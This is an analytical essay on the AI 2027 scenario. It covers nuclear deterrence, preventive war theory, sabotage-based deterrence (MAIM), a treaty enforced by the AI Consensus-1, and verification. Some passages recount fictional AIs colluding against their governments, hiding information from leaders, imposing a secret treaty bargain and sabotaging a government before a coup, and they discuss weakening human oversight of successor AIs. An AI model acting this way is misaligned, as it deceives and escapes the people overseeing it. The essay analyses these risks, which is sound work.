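Submarine-hunting drones would need long sea trials. By the earlier search figures, 3,000 drones need 15 to 75 days to be fairly sure of finding one submarine, depending on their detection range. Five rounds of testing would therefore take between two and a half months and just over a year, even if engineers fixed the faults between rounds instantly. The navy could run trials in several seas at once, but it could test the drones only against its own submarines.

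Launch capacity limits how quickly interceptors can be put in orbit. Pimpale's cost figures imply that each weighs about a tonne, so 100,000 would weigh about 100,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 5,000 flights by a rocket that carries 20 tonnes, or 1,000 by one that carries 100 tonnes. Completing 1,000 flights in a year would require nearly three a day. Robots could build more rockets and launch pads, but those would also need testing.

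The closest real programme is Golden Dome. The Trump administration estimates it will take three years to build, which the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. The United States will not begin launching the satellites that might track missile trucks until 2028, the year the arms buildup starts in the story.

Armed forces then have to learn to use what they receive. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. The interviewees often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. In *AI 2027*, American commanders overcome this problem by handing more of the work to Agent-5. That may be enough for drones that operate alone, but a disarming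 strike would have to combine new sensors and interceptors with existing missiles, submarines and crews, and work the first time.

Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow it. In the first year or two, shortages of finished parts such as reducers would matter more than shortages of ore.

### What a threatened country can do

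The defender also faces physical limits, but many of its best measures use equipment it already has. The timings below are rough judgements, except the one for decoys, which follows Pimpale.

| Measure | Time needed | Effect on the risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|
| Send more submarines to sea and missile trucks onto the roads | Days to weeks | Less need to fire quickly, but a rival may see preparations for an attack |
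| Build decoys and cover roads | Months | Small |
| Load stored warheads onto missiles | Weeks to months | Higher if many warheads sit in a few silos |
| Adopt launch on warning | Short, if the sensors exist | Higher, because a false alarm could trigger a launch |
| Develop nuclear torpedoes or hide bombs abroad | Months to years | Higher for hidden bombs, whose discovery could look like the start of an attack |

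Neither country would have to make new warheads at first, because the United States has about 1,900 that are not deployed and China keeps nearly all of its own in storage. But new submarines take so long to build that they may be obsolete by the time they enter service. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so the following decade would bring a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners expected by the end of that submarine's service life. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it shows why a defender might prefer decoys, which it can replace every few months.

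Launch on warning is quick and cheap to adopt, but it is the most dangerous measure in the table. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and leaders would launch in response to one in a hundred. The chance of accidental war is then 0.1% a year. If unfamiliar weapons raise the rate to one false alarm a year, that chance rises to 1%. Having less time to check each alarm would raise it further.

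Countermeasures could cause a nuclear war before the weapons that prompted them are built, even if those weapons would never have worked. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning if they merely believe their deterrent is weakening. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive AI, but in their interview they also warn of arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

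### Do deterrents only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because each past improvement came slowly enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces.

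According to the essay, a nuclear arsenal still protects a country in the age of AI, but only for a while. An attacker can't be sure that a first strike would succeed, so it waits. The defender can use that time to make its forces harder to destroy, which delays an attack further. This can continue until technology stops changing so quickly, but only if the defender's own AI and industry keep pace. By this reasoning, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has AI of its own. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers are weaker still. Unless another country supplies them with AI, their weapons and economies would gradually become obsolete.

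Such a gap could open quickly at these growth rates. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every year while the other doesn't grow, the first will be 32 times as large as the second after five years.

A country can retaliate without an equal economy, and being 32 times richer doesn't make an attacker 32 times better at finding a submarine. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that arsenals may resist advanced AI because the weapons and their launch systems are relatively unsophisticated. Torpedoes and smuggled bombs could get around a missile shield, and the essay adds that a desperate state could threaten to detonate, on its own soil, a bomb built to maximize fallout. Russia might also get better AI from China, or use freely available models a few years behind the best.

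This reply works better against the claim that an attacker will eventually disarm Russia than against the claim that Russia will lose its power. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed with its arsenal intact. Nuclear weapons would offer little protection against a much richer rival that pressed for one concession after another, each too small to justify nuclear war. The author notes that even such pressure is risky, because nobody can predict which demand would make a leader escalate.

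Deterrence also gives the defender time to adapt only if the attacker fears retaliation. A reader commenting on the essay argues that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, since surviving copies could rebuild. But the AIs in the race ending would rather bargain than fight.

### When both sides rearm

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario greatly increases the leading AI's capabilities while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can at least equip buildings with sensors and air filters against biological attack. Defence becomes unrealistic mainly when one side gets very far ahead. His criticism applies better to the 2030 takeover than to the arms race before it, in which both countries build interceptors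 and missiles designed to evade them.

How much more the leading side can produce than its rival depends on the size of its lead. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A three-month head start, about what OpenBrain has late in 2027 in the race ending, means only 19% more.

In an invented example, an attacker needs 60 months to build a weapon without AI. The defender notices after 12 months, when a fifth of the work is done, and needs another 24 months to prepare a response. AI then lets one side or both work five times faster.

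| Case | Weapon ready | Answer ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Month 60 | Month 36 | Defender ready 24 months early |
| AI helps only the attacker | Month 12 | Month 26 | Defender exposed for 14 months |
| AI helps both | Month 12 | Month 7 | Defender ready 5 months early |
| AI helps both, but noticing still takes 12 months | Month 12 | Month 17 | Defender exposed for 5 months |

When both sides speed up equally, the defender still finishes first, but its margin shrinks from two years to five months. A slow intelligence service or an indecisive government can use up that margin. A two-sided race is therefore safer than a one-sided lead, though it leaves much less room for delay than the Cold War did.

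In the story, China's ability to keep up also depends on DeepCent-2, which doesn't share China's goals. It has a reason to keep China well armed for a time, because it would have less to bargain with if China were weak. But it controls much of the information that would show Chinese leaders they were falling behind.

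## Why does neither side strike while it still can?

A country that doubts it can adapt in time might attack before the gap opens. In both endings of *AI 2027*, each government has reason to consider this at some point, but neither goes through with it.

### China's behaviour in the two endings

By August 2027, before the story splits, Chinese leaders have concluded that a small lead in AI now will later become a critical military advantage, and that the United States will have it. Their response differs between the two endings.

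In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November. The General Secretary fears regime change and offers large concessions for a pause, but is refused. The story mentions no Chinese threat after that. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up by December, yet Chinese leaders consider war, and by February they are making vague threats. China is therefore more aggressive in the ending where its AI is doing better.

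In the slowdown ending, *AI 2027* attributes the threats to Chinese leaders' fear that they can never close OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain has just bought its American rivals' chips and has five times DeepCent's computing power. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes no such purchase and has only about twice DeepCent's computing power, but China still has plenty to fear. In August its AIs were making research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's were making it 25 times faster, and the gap was likely to widen.

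AI 2027 doesn't explain why China stays quiet after the President turns it down. In the race ending, this gap lasts two or three months. By early 2028, DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 have agreed to help each other and the Chinese AIs are steering Beijing towards rearmament, which explains China's behaviour from then on. In the slowdown ending, the gap lasts about seven months, from December until DeepCent-2 proposes its bargain in July.

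Fear of AI itself might explain the milder response. Chinese researchers have convinced the General Secretary that the AIs could be misaligned, and a pause in both countries would protect him from a rogue AI in either one. A war would push both countries to deploy their AIs faster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race with game theory and finds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. But Chinese leaders in the slowdown ending make threats even though they also suspect that their own AI is misaligned.

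### When a declining state fights

War destroys things, so two states should both prefer a deal that gives each what it could expect to win by fighting. The standard theory of preventive war explains why they may fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed how such a deal can fail when power is shifting. The rising state may promise to treat its rival well, but once it is stronger, it has no reason to keep the promise and nobody can force it to. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same problem lies behind several other explanations of war, and that large, fast shifts in power make it dangerous.

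In a simplified version of the argument, the thing in dispute is worth 1, and the declining state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ later. A war now would do c₁ of damage to the declining state, and a later war would do c₂ of damage to the rising state.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect p₁ − c₁.
- If it waits, the rising state could later fight and expect 1 − p₂ − c₂, so it will accept no deal that gives it less. The most the declining state can hope to keep is what remains, p₂ + c₂.
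- The declining state therefore does better by fighting now if p₁ − c₁ > p₂ + c₂, which is the same as p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂.

A declining state gains by attacking when waiting would reduce its chances of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Any immediate, irreversible concession by the rising state makes peace more attractive. An agreement that stops the shift in power, such as a pause both sides can verify, removes this incentive to attack.

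In an example with invented numbers, the dispute is worth 100 points to each side. China has a 50% chance of winning a conventional war now and a 10% chance later, and the war takes 10 points from each side, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 50 − 10, or 40, to China. The best peace China could get later is worth 10 + 10, or 20, so it should fight now.

Including nuclear weapons changes the answer. Let r be the chance that a war turns nuclear, and assume each side loses a further 200 points if it does, twice the value of everything in dispute.

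| Case | Value of fighting now | Best peace later | War pays if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to keep its deterrent | 40 − 200r | 20 + 200r | 5% |
| China expects to lose its deterrent and any chance of winning | 40 − 200r | 10 | 15% |
| The same, but China's chance of winning now is only 25% | 15 − 200r | 10 | 2.5% |

In the first row, nuclear retaliation discourages war in two ways. It makes fighting now more dangerous, and it would let even a weakened China do terrible harm later, so the United States would have to concede more to China in any deal. If Chinese leaders expect, even wrongly, that AI will take away their deterrent, the second effect disappears, and they can accept three times as much nuclear risk.

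The endings may differ because, as the last row suggests, a China that has already fallen behind has less to gain from fighting than one that is level but about to fall behind. This explanation only works if a three-month lead in AI already affects who would win a war. In November 2027 the lead has barely reached the armed forces, and the two countries would fight mostly with the ships, aircraft and missiles they have today. The lead could matter at once in cyberwarfare, which Agent-5 has just offered to take on. Otherwise, China's chances of winning should be about the same in both endings, and the contrast between them remains odd.

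### The American motive

The United States also loses ground in the slowdown ending, because OpenBrain spends October training a weaker AI while DeepCent catches up. The White House had prepared for this in August by asking for a plan to attack Chinese datacenters if America's lead came under threat.

The President can gain the same advantage over China without a strike. In August, OpenBrain had 20% of the world's AI computing power and China had 10%, with 60% of China's share at the Tianwan site. Destroying the site would have left a ratio of 20 to 4, or five to one. Buying out the other American companies produces the same ratio, 50 to 10, without bombing a nuclear power plant. This gives the United States a good reason for restraint, but it also gives China its reason for considering war.

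A leading state might also attack to stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the only country with human-level AI could be tempted to conquer its rivals before they develop their own. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to gain the advantages of AI as well as to deny them to others. In the race ending, the President does not seem tempted, because he already expects to win.

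### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

In the early Cold War, the United States considered using force against two hostile nuclear programmes, first the Soviet Union's and then China's. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union in those years. In spring 1950, President Truman's advisers considered a preventive attack in a policy paper, NSC-68, and rejected it. They doubted that atomic bombing alone would make the Soviet government surrender, expected that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

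In the early 1960s, American officials studied ways to cripple China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence for restraint in the scenario than the Soviet case. The United States had tens of thousands of warheads in 1964, and a State Department study that year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. In the theory's terms, p₁ − p₂ was small. The Soviet case is closer to the scenario because American leaders in 1950 knew they were about to lose a huge advantage. They still held back, partly because they didn't think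 an attack would achieve its aim.

In both cases the state considering an attack was the stronger one, and its survival was not at immediate risk. In the scenario, China's leaders think their country's survival might be at immediate risk. Israel did attack Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little in return, whereas the United States could destroy China.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 may be a better guide to desperation. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, cites it as a case of a state starting a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's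 Perry World House that examines whether the race could lead to war. But Japan didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. No case on record combines that degree of desperation with a nuclear-armed enemy, so we can't tell from history how Chinese leaders would choose.

### Steps short of nuclear war

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI has options well short of a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as an escalation ladder, and the scenario's characters go only partway up it.

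| Step | Examples from the ladder | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices | China has had spies in OpenBrain for years |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail | China steals Agent-2, and both countries sabotage each other |
| Open cyberattack | Attacking datacenters or power plants, deleting code | Disrupting the Chinese site's power is one of the best American options |
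| Physical attack | Striking datacenters or the power plants that supply them | The Pentagon plans for it but never does it |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacenters, threatening other assets | Both countries move forces near Taiwan, and China makes vague threats |

Cyber sabotage is the only form of attack that continues throughout the slowdown ending. It slows both companies, DeepCent more than OpenBrain. AI 2027 cites a theoretical paper and interprets it as predicting that defence will eventually gain the advantage in cyberwarfare as AI improves. Sabotage at this level delays a project without stopping it, which allows time for some other solution.

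Strikes on datacenters would help the United States far more than China. Most of China's computing power is at one site, while OpenBrain's is spread across campuses around the country. If China destroyed half of OpenBrain's chips in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain would still have 25 units against DeepCent's 10. China would have to destroy 80% of them to bring OpenBrain level with DeepCent, and the United States has more chips outside OpenBrain, though they are harder to use. China would be starting a war with a nuclear power and would probably still have less computing power afterward.

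Action against Taiwan is more tempting, since Chinese leaders have other reasons to want the island. Some Party members were already discussing a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026. But either would slow American AI only gradually. In the story, the world's stock of AI chips doubles in roughly a year. At that rate, three months without new chips would leave OpenBrain with about 16% fewer than it would otherwise have. China would also lose its supply of smuggled Taiwanese chips, and the United States might send its fleet.

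Nuclear threats are the easiest to make but the hardest to believe. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if its army is weaker. A government that fears for its own survival might accept more risk than one that only wants a bigger lead, so it is dangerous to invade or overthrow. Its threat to start a nuclear war over another month of American AI research is less convincing, because no single month is obviously worth a nuclear war.

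Goldstein and Salib describe the same limit from the American side. The United States couldn't credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion of Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk Russian retaliation. They expect that if deterrence survives, a country that wins the AI race could fight and win proxy wars almost at will, but its rivals' homelands would stay safe. China might then lose any hope of taking Taiwan, and yet never face an attack that would justify using its nuclear arsenal.

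### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They expect any great power to disable such a project rather than wait to find out which would happen, starting with covert sabotage and going as far as missiles if necessary. Because each government would know this, they argue, none would make an open bid for dominance.

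*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking AI dominance, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Datacenters above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished.

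Governments would still have to maintain the arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree on what each step of escalation means, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals inspect AI projects so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They present the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for verification.

MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence because sabotage has to come before the rival builds a superintelligence, which may be able to defend itself once it exists. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters even if a submarine would carry it out weeks after an attack. Under MAIM, a government that misjudges its rival's progress by a few weeks could miss its only chance, which gives it a reason to act early.

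*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues among other objections that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this in their original argument. They rely mainly on cyberattacks, think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and add that a state could threaten assets unrelated to AI. In the scenario, the objection holds for Chinese strikes on America but much less for American strikes on Tianwan.

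The RAND researcher also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AIs that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. In the scenario, neither government has agreed to such inspections by the time they are needed. China loses its last spy in OpenBrain in August 2027, so it would have to guess how far ahead Agent-5 is.

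It also isn't obvious which advance in AI should trigger an attack. OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research by a factor of 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September. Agreeing on a limit in advance could help, but each government would want it set just above its own best model.

Retaliation in kind may not deter such attacks either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker AI project to ruin a stronger one. The victim would have to threaten something worse, which brings the two countries closer to general war. He also notes that making AI facilities harder to attack conflicts with leaving them vulnerable to reassure a rival. The American industry would be difficult to make convincingly vulnerable because it is so large and so widely dispersed among private companies.

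*AI 2027* cites the MAIM argument in a note to its sentence about China considering war, and says that the logic of mutual destruction applies to AI "to some extent". The plot gives the argument little support. Both countries build a superintelligence in both endings, and neither disables the other's project first. The immediate reason is that sabotage is harder in the story than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. The first American cyberattacks achieve little because China has cut its main site off from outside networks.

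Another approach is to make attacks less worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons, whoever leads the race. Unlike MAIM, their strategy doesn't require a country to know exactly when its rival is about to succeed. The strategy might have calmed American leaders in the scenario, but China's problem is falling behind, and resilient datacenters wouldn't help it catch up.

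### The case for war

Speed is the strongest reason to expect an attack. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that the Cold War superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutual destruction, build military contacts and agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings. With AI, the balance could change within weeks or months. If a state believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, he thinks it could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information.

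A country that expects to win also has a motive to strike first, and it comes from the same belief that makes the race worth winning. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that if a state believes the winner will control the future, it may attack to bring even a small chance of losing close to zero.

The governments in the scenario do little to weaken these motives. Mueller says reassurance can prevent an attack by making peace look better than war, and he advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI could do to its rivals. In the race ending, the President rejects a pause without making a counteroffer. In the slowdown ending, he adopts a strategy whose slogan is that China loses. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that waiting would never get them a better deal.

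### The case for restraint

Thirty years after his work on preventive war, Fearon argues that losing the AI race wouldn't leave a nuclear power at the winner's mercy. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If China could still destroy a few American cities, the United States couldn't safely invade it, however good American drones were. China would then be in the first row of the example's table and have good reason to wait.

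He also thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI improves the odds of success. The attack would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together, and he thinks leaders would rarely find the possible gains worth the risk. The earlier evidence on submarines, decoys and interceptors supports his view of the technology. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

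Even a great advantage might not let the winner impose its will. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Superintelligence could be a much greater advantage, but Chinese leaders who remember those failures might still doubt that a three-month lead would bring down their government.

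China might also see advantages in waiting. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the United States make the breakthrough, copy it, and then put it to use faster. They might doubt that Washington could control an AI that a private company had built. China behaves much like this in the scenario when it steals Agent-2. The strategy looks worse from August 2027 onward, once China has lost its last spy and the United States has tightened its chip controls.

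Leaders also tend to avoid gambles when they can see how large the risk is. Mueller observes that hostility between states is common but wars between them have been rare, particularly in the past 80 years. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because leaders can see so clearly how much they would lose. Smaller attacks are harder to prevent, since the attacker expects to lose less and may hope to remain anonymous.

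### How plausible is seven months of peace?

The evidence fits one part of the scenario's restraint well, the absence of a deliberate Chinese nuclear attack or an American attack on China's arsenal. China would risk its own destruction to avoid a danger that might never arrive, and it would probably fail to destroy enough American chips. The United States would be taking a similar gamble when it already expects to win.

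The absence of any limited attack is harder to believe. Both countries are already sabotaging each other, American agents may be interfering with the power supply at a nuclear plant, and China was preparing to invade Taiwan before the race reached its peak. Either government could order a blockade or a strike on a single site without deciding on nuclear war. If the chance of such an attack were 5% a month, the chance of avoiding one for the seven months from December to July would be 0.95^7, or about 70%. At 10% a month, it would be about 48%. These monthly rates are guesses, but peace can be the most likely outcome in any given month and still be far from certain over the whole period.

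Experts disagree about whether shortening that period would make it safer. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from states misjudging each other during a long stretch of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger. The race in the scenario has the speed that worries him but lacks the openness Kreps wants. China can't see into OpenBrain, the United States can't examine DeepCent-2, and both governments have only months to decide.

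A limited attack could then become the kind of crisis Fearon fears. If American missiles hit the reactors at Tianwan, or Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan, each government would have to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming next. In the race ending, American officers would make that judgement after Agent-5 had told them China was working on an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and Chinese leaders would have heard the same about the United States.

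## Would the treaty keep the peace between states that keep their warheads?

In the slowdown ending, the danger of such a crisis falls after both governments accept the treaty of July 2028. *AI 2027* suggests that the peace could last because, once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AI systems in its own country. This reasoning works for armies that depend on AI, but both countries also appear to keep their nuclear weapons, which depend on AI much less.

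### The civil war claim

By May 2028 the new robots take their instructions over the internet from large AIs in datacenters. A robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller onboard AI, which can manage most simple jobs. If Consensus-1 ran the datacenters, a president who ordered a robot invasion would get no planning from them for the robot soldiers, and the factories would stop building replacements.

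An AI-assisted nuclear first strike would be even harder. Within minutes, the attacker would have to combine signals from thousands of undersea drones, follow moving launchers by satellite and direct interceptors. Human staff could hardly do this alone, so Consensus-1 could prevent the strike by refusing to help or by warning the other country. The treaty therefore offers real protection against the attack that both governments fear most.

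It may not cover every new weapon. The story describes new chips going into datacenters, but the small attack drones on Agent-5's list would carry their own chips and work without a signal. Once somebody launched them, Consensus-1 could no longer stop them by withdrawing its help. To prevent this, the two countries would also have to replace the chips inside drones and missiles, which AI 2027 doesn't mention.

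Consensus-1 would have little control over an ordinary nuclear launch, which needs no new chips. A missile submarine has its own crew, reactor and guidance computers, and needs only a valid order to launch.

A leader could therefore order a launch without first winning the civil war. The war might come afterwards, since Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty and would run much of what survived in the attacker's own country. That would add to the punishment of nuclear retaliation, but a leader who has already accepted the loss of several cities is unlikely to be deterred by the robots.

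Consensus-1 could stop the missiles only by shooting them down or by cutting the links between leaders and launch crews. Reliable interception is very difficult, and both governments would have to give Consensus-1 power over their nuclear command systems for it to cut the links. AI 2027 doesn't mention either government agreeing to that.

### Do the remaining warheads help?

Each country could regard its arsenal as insurance in case the other breaks the treaty. But as long as the warheads exist, someone may launch them by mistake.

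Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country faces a 1% chance each year that its partner will break the treaty and conquer it, a loss of 100 points. A survivable arsenal would prevent conquest and limit the partner to bullying, a loss of 20 points. An accidental nuclear war would be a loss of 200 points.

| Yearly chance of accidental war | Expected yearly loss with arsenals | Expected yearly loss without them |
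|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 from betrayal + 0.2 from accidents = 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4% | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 | 1 |

The arsenals are worth keeping here only if the chance of an accident stays below 0.4% a year. In the earlier example of launch on warning, the chance reached 1%. The two governments could lower it by relying on submarines and dispersed launchers instead of launch on warning. The treaty would make this easier, since it reduces the fear of a surprise attack, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether they try.

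Getting rid of all the warheads would bring a different problem, because either country could secretly keep ten and become the only nuclear power of the two. Hiding ten extra warheads gains a country nothing when both keep hundreds.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence doesn't end coercion or intense competition between states, or even the risk of outright war. The treaty also leaves out Russia, which could still launch its missiles regardless of Consensus-1. The treaty prevents a war between the United States and China, but it doesn't keep China independent, and China's arsenal doesn't save its government. In 2030 the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup follows. No foreign army invades, so Chinese leaders have no obvious target for retaliation. Countries then join a world government under what *AI 2027* calls "obvious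 US control".

### The months of chip replacement

The United States starts with five times as much computing power as China, so replacing chips at an equal pace wouldn't restrain it until it had replaced 40% of its own. China's pace doesn't affect that figure, because any AI running on Chinese chips would resist an American betrayal.

A safer rule would have the United States replace its chips first. China would remain heavily outmatched, so it couldn't exploit the delay before replacing its own.

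China would be exposed for nearly four months while 40% of OpenBrain's and DeepCent's chips were replaced, if every factory switched to the new design at once and the new chips were no faster than the old ones. This estimate uses the story's production rate, at which factories make about as many AI chips in a year as existed at its start. Replacing American chips first would cut the time to a little over three months. The warheads would be most useful to the treaty during this period, before its own enforcement works. The swap would give China almost no protection until enough chips were replaced, so China would have to rely on its nuclear weapons and on America's satisfaction with the secret bargain.

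A hidden datacenter is less of a problem during these months. It could do research, but a disarming strike also needs factories, sea trials and launches into orbit, which are much harder to hide than a datacenter.

### Who checks Consensus-1?

Inspectors could count the new chips and compare the software on a sample of them to confirm that both countries run the same model. They still wouldn't know whether the model will enforce terms they haven't seen.

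In the slowdown ending, only the Americans know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and even they rely on each AI to help check or design the next. OpenBrain's researchers can read Safer-2's reasoning. Safer-2 helps them check Safer-3, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, and Safer-4 helps design Consensus-1. By April 2028 the AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and if it is misaligned, the researchers won't know until it is too late. If each of the three steps after Safer-2 has a 95% chance of preserving the intended goals, the chance that all three do is about 86%.

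If one step fails, the same procedure produces the sham treaty of the race ending. The table shows what Consensus-1 would probably enforce in each case. The scenario describes only the second and fourth cases.

| AIs that design Consensus-1 | What it enforces | Governments deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Both aligned | A compromise that both governments understand | Neither |
| Only the American AI aligned | A secret bargain that favours the United States | China |
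| Only the Chinese AI aligned | A secret bargain at America's expense | The United States |
| Neither aligned | The goals of the two AIs | Both |

In the slowdown ending, one aligned AI is enough to save humanity, but this is partly luck. If DeepCent-2 had been stronger, or had wanted Earth's land and energy for itself, the aligned Safer-4 might have had to accept much worse terms for humanity.

### Verification and nuclear arms control

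An appendix to the scenario lists four ways to check a US–China agreement on AI. Three of them resemble methods that inspectors and spies already use for nuclear weapons.

| Option in *AI 2027* | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Satellites that count silos and submarines | Spies may miss a training run on a well-guarded hidden server |
| Switching chips off | Removing missiles from service | Very costly, and owners can switch the chips back on |
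| Monitoring devices on chips | Seals and cameras that inspectors leave at nuclear sites | Someone may tamper with the devices |
| AI lie detectors | None | Politicians don't want them |

AI 2027 treats spying as the easiest of these to defeat. Lie detectors would let each government question the other's officials directly about cheating. Today's detectors work badly. Advanced AI might fix that, but politicians have reasons to avoid a machine that exposes lies. Even a perfect detector would have missed the deception in the slowdown ending, because Chinese leaders could truthfully have said that they knew of no secret terms.

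Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task because they mostly count objects. AI inspectors would have to check how chips are being used, since a chip that serves customers in the morning can train a new model in the afternoon. New START allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia gained a decisive advantage in those six years, because both still had forces that could survive an attack. If AI advances as fast as it does in the scenario, six weeks without inspections could be more dangerous than those six years were.

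Consensus-1 would solve the problem of treaties that lapse. New START had an end date, and either country could leave with three months' notice, whereas neither government could order Consensus-1 to stop enforcing its treaty. But that also means neither government could easily correct a clause that the negotiators worded badly or that Consensus-1 interprets strangely.

In early 2026 there was little sign that the real United States and China would reach an arms control agreement on AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that Chinese leaders probably don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and think that time is on their side. He worries that even if both governments wanted a deal, chip smuggling could ruin it, because China might not know where all its own chips were and so couldn't prove its good faith. By contrast, the United States and Russia each knew how many missiles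 they had under New START.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the deal that Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommended in July 2026, would slow AI research, make companies publish how they train their models and let other countries catch up. It also aims to keep the progress reversible. Governments would negotiate throughout. Kokotajlo compares this to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project.

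It matters whether the deal can be reversed, because companies can keep building datacenters while research is paused. Suppose the two countries are a year from superintelligence in 2029 and agree to wait. If the deal collapses in 2033, Kokotajlo thinks the extra computing power might get them there in about a month. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a faster race adds little danger if racing today is already 99% likely to cause extinction. But if the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, the computing power built up during the pause could make the race much more dangerous.

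Plan A proposes to keep the peace through "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each country would be able to destroy the other's new datacenters. Kokotajlo described two methods for this to 80,000 Hours and would use both.

- Each new chip would need to keep receiving a code from the rival country. If China stopped sending codes, the new American chips would stop working, and the United States could do the same to China's.
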